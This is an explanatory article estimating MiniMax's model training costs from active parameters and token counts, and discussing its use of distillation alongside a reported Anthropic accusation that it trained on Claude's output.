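A company that spends less on developing a model can also afford to charge less for it. MiniMax spent $522 million on research and development from 2022 to 2025, which paid for video, speech and music models as well as text models. It had 568 full-time employees in June 2026.

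The small number of active parameters makes training cheaper, too. Training takes roughly six operations per active parameter for each token of training text, three times as many as running the model. MiniMax trained the M2 base model on 29.2 trillion tokens, so the arithmetic comes to:

6 × 9.8 billion × 29.2 trillion ≈ 1.7 × 10²⁴ operations

If a chip performs 300 trillion operations per second in practice, training takes about 1.6 million chip-hours, which costs $3.2 million at $2 an hour. Training a dense model with 230 billion parameters on the same text would cost about $75 million. The estimate leaves out the computation for attention, and the true figure could easily be twice as high.

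Even so, the main training run would have cost only about 1% of what MiniMax spent on research in the first half of 2026. The rest has to pay for failed experiments, reinforcement learning, other kinds of models and staff. The low cost of the main run doesn't mean the model was cheap to develop.

MiniMax also saved some work by training on other models' output. Its technical report says it distilled some training examples from "strong teacher models", which it doesn't name. In distillation, a developer has one model write answers or solve tasks, then trains another on the results. This can be much cheaper than paying experts to write the examples or letting the new model find good solutions by trial and error. A developer can use its own earlier models as teachers, or open-weight models whose licences allow it.

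In February 2026, the month M2.5 was released, Anthropic accused MiniMax of improper training involving Claude, according to CnTechPost's *MiniMax reports 159% revenue surge in 1st post-IPO earnings*. The article's only sentence on the matter is garbled and reads as if MiniMax had trained Claude, but the accusation makes sense only if MiniMax used Claude's output to train its own models.

The wording of MiniMax's technical report neither supports nor contradicts the accusation, because "strong teacher models" could include Claude but could just as well mean models that MiniMax was allowed to use. Anthropic is a competitor and its accusation isn't proof, but it can see how customers use its API, so it is better placed than most to notice such a pattern.

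If Anthropic is right, its research spending paid for part of M2.5's ability, which would help explain how MiniMax could match Opus on some tasks with a much smaller budget. That spending wouldn't explain the low cost of serving M2.5, because a server does the same work for each token regardless of where the training examples came from.
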